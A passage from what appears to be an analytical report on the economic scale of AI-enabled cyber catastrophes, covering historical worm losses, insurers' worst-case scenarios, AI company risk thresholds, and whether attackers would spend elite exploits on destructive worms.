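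Project Glasswing applied the same idea on a larger scale and gave defenders about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But many volunteers could not use this head start, and open-source maintainers patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them in the first weeks.

### Twenty-four catastrophes or none

The historical record is more reassuring than the forecasts. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2024, counting only events that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, an average of $14.8 billion each. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone.

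"Catastrophe" is an insurers' term here. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) notes that the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them fairly small. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Covid-19 pandemic, reserves the word for events with casualties and mass destruction, and concludes that no cyberattack has ever been one. The count of 24 under the insurers' definition is therefore compatible with CSIS's count of zero, and neither count includes a society-wide collapse.

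The older losses are very uncertain. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for $146 billion of the total. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of Johansmeyer's sources are popular lists of the worst viruses that give no method for their numbers. He acknowledges this, calling his figure for one 1998 virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

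Johansmeyer argues that any exaggeration in the old figures strengthens his conclusion, since even the exaggerated losses were manageable. He also points out that 82% of the losses came before 2005, and that no event since 2009 has reached the average. Both points are good evidence that large losses have not been growing steadily, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because they come from a period when elite exploits were scarce. The decline also followed big improvements in Microsoft's security, and AI may undo part of that progress.

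He thinks the losses are modest because people can reverse most cyber damage. He writes in War on the Rocks that after a hurricane, crews have to reach tens of thousands of damaged places, sometimes through debris. Computers are often easier to restore. The CrowdStrike failure cost about $1.7 billion by the estimate he prefers, or $200 for each of the 8.5 million affected machines. A competing estimate of $5.4 billion works out to about $635 per machine.

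NotPetya, which destroyed data, cost about $15,000 for each of the roughly 670,000 machines it hit. Reversibility therefore limits the cost of accidents much more than the cost of attacks meant to do lasting damage. At the same cost per machine, a similar attack on 8.5 million machines would cost nearly $130 billion. The real cost would probably be lower, for the same reasons that the WannaCry projections were too high.

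### Insurers' worst cases

Insurers need to know how much they might pay in a single bad year, so they imagine events worse than any on record. Lloyd's of London has published or commissioned several such scenarios. The cloud figures come from Fortune (2017), and Johansmeyer cites the scenarios from 2015 and 2023.

| Scenario | Year published | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers black out the north-eastern United States | 2015 | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
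| Hackers attack cloud services | 2017 | $53 billion on average, up to $121 billion |
| Ransomware spreads by email | 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion |
| Hackers attack the global financial system | 2023 | $3.5 trillion over five years |

Most of the damage in these scenarios is lost business. In the largest ransomware case, victims pay $2 billion in ransoms, while lost productivity and consumption among the companies hit directly come to $112 billion. The totals therefore depend heavily on how long systems stay down, which is one of the hardest things to predict.

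The $3.5 trillion loss in the scenario is about ten times all the losses in Johansmeyer's record combined. He finds such predictions hard to believe because they extrapolate so far from so little data. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but a weaker one to dismiss the scenario, since banks depend on a few shared payment systems and no past attack has stopped them all for long. Spread over five years, the loss would be $700 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. The world economy could absorb that, although the companies and countries hit hardest might not.

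### Where companies draw the line

A damage estimate becomes useful to an AI company once the company has decided how much risk is too much. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI's framework covers capabilities that could do more than $100 billion in damage. A repeat of WannaCry would reach California's threshold. A repeat of NotPetya would easily exceed it but fall far short of OpenAI's, which only a worst-case worm might reach.

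Most companies define their limits by what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules. A model reaches Amazon's critical threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, which is close to the advance GovAI imagined. Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud or an automated attack on a well-protected network. Nvidia and some others acknowledged the risk but had not set a threshold.

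Jackson and colleagues think many of these thresholds are too loosely connected to evidence about real harm. They suggest using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked causes and effects with a probability for each link. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

For example, suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would bring about GovAI's advance. It gives the model a test that 90% of such models would pass, along with 30% of weaker ones. If the model passes, the 20% rises to 43%. The superforecasters put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 15% with the advance and 5% without it, so the company's estimate of that chance rises from 7% to 9.3%. If the company had set its limit at 8%, the new estimate would exceed it.

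The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs would be guesses. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate their approach on phishing, which is common enough to produce plenty of data. Major worms are so rare that even a good network would depend on surveys like GovAI's. People could still use the network to see which guesses they disagree about.

### Whether attackers would save their best exploits

One of the largest disagreements is about what attackers would choose to do. Kevin Mandia argues that they would save their best exploits for a few targets, but this argument depends on good exploits being scarce.

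Exploit prices show why this reasoning has been sound. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, according to Halstead and Righetti. An attacker who uses one quietly can keep it for years, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, the exploit that later spread WannaCry, but a worm reveals its exploit within hours. WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransoms, so anyone who had bought EternalBlue at the market price would have lost most of the money.

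But WannaCry's makers paid nothing for their exploit, because the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. Within about two months of the leak, two states had used the NSA's tools in worms that spread around the world. This is the best evidence that Mandia's reasoning weakens when exploits are cheap. If a replacement exploit cost $20,000, even WannaCry's low earnings would have covered it more than ten times over.

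The same leak offers some evidence for Mandia's view. Anyone could download the tools, yet no criminal gang or lone hacker launched a major worm with them. Halstead and Righetti suggest that these attackers may have run out of time, since the exploits were useful for only about three months before most victims had patches. An attacker using AI might need much less time.

Other reasons for restraint don't depend on the price of exploits. A worm draws attention from police and governments, and it can spread back to its makers' own country, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. Thieves can also earn more from one well-chosen target than from a worm. North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, more than 300 times what WannaCry collected. Even states with excellent exploits have done limited damage so far. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts their total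 at $40 billion over 26 years.

Mandia may therefore still be right about most states and most criminals who want money. His argument doesn't apply to people who want destruction for its own sake, because they have never had good exploits to waste. About a quarter of the major worms since 1998 may have aimed at broad destruction, and individuals wrote most of the ones whose authors are known.

GovAI's respondents disagreed about the groups in between, such as criminal gangs and terrorists. Halstead and Righetti gave a 4% chance that at least one experienced team of ten would release a destructive worm in a given year if it could. The median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. If AI gave all such teams elite exploits, but only a third of them could do the rest of the work, the yearly chance of a worm from such a team would be about 1% using Halstead and Righetti's estimate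 and about 30% using the superforecasters'.

Axios also interviewed other former officials and security experts. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, but didn't know whether it would take one year or five. The group tended to think that an accident was at least as likely as a deliberate attack to cause a crisis. If so, Mandia's argument covers only about half the danger, because accidents don't involve planning or saving weapons.

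### Harm that the figures leave out

GovAI's estimate covers only worms that lock, wipe or corrupt data. It excludes worms that steal data, build botnets or change their own code after release. The swarm that Dario Amodei warned of would build a botnet and could rewrite its own code, so its damage would come on top of the estimate. The study also leaves out deaths and political effects.

The totals include almost none of the harm from data exposure. Johansmeyer puts the cost of the MOVEit thefts at $1 billion, or about $11 for each of the roughly 95 million people affected. That might pay for a few letters and a few months of credit monitoring, but it does not measure the harm to people like the Vastaamo patients, whose therapy notes were read by strangers. His record also excludes attacks on a single company, such as the Equifax breach, which cost $1.4 billion according to The Loop. The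 same rule would exclude the $6.3 billion theft from Binance.

The cost of lost trust is even harder to measure. A shop that closes its website for good after a wave of attacks loses sales for years, and nobody adds those losses to the cost of a particular worm. If distrust of the internet cut world output by 0.5% for one year, the loss would be more than $500 billion, which exceeds Johansmeyer's total for 1998 to 2024. Some of the missing sales would move to physical shops, so the real loss might be smaller than the drop in online trade.
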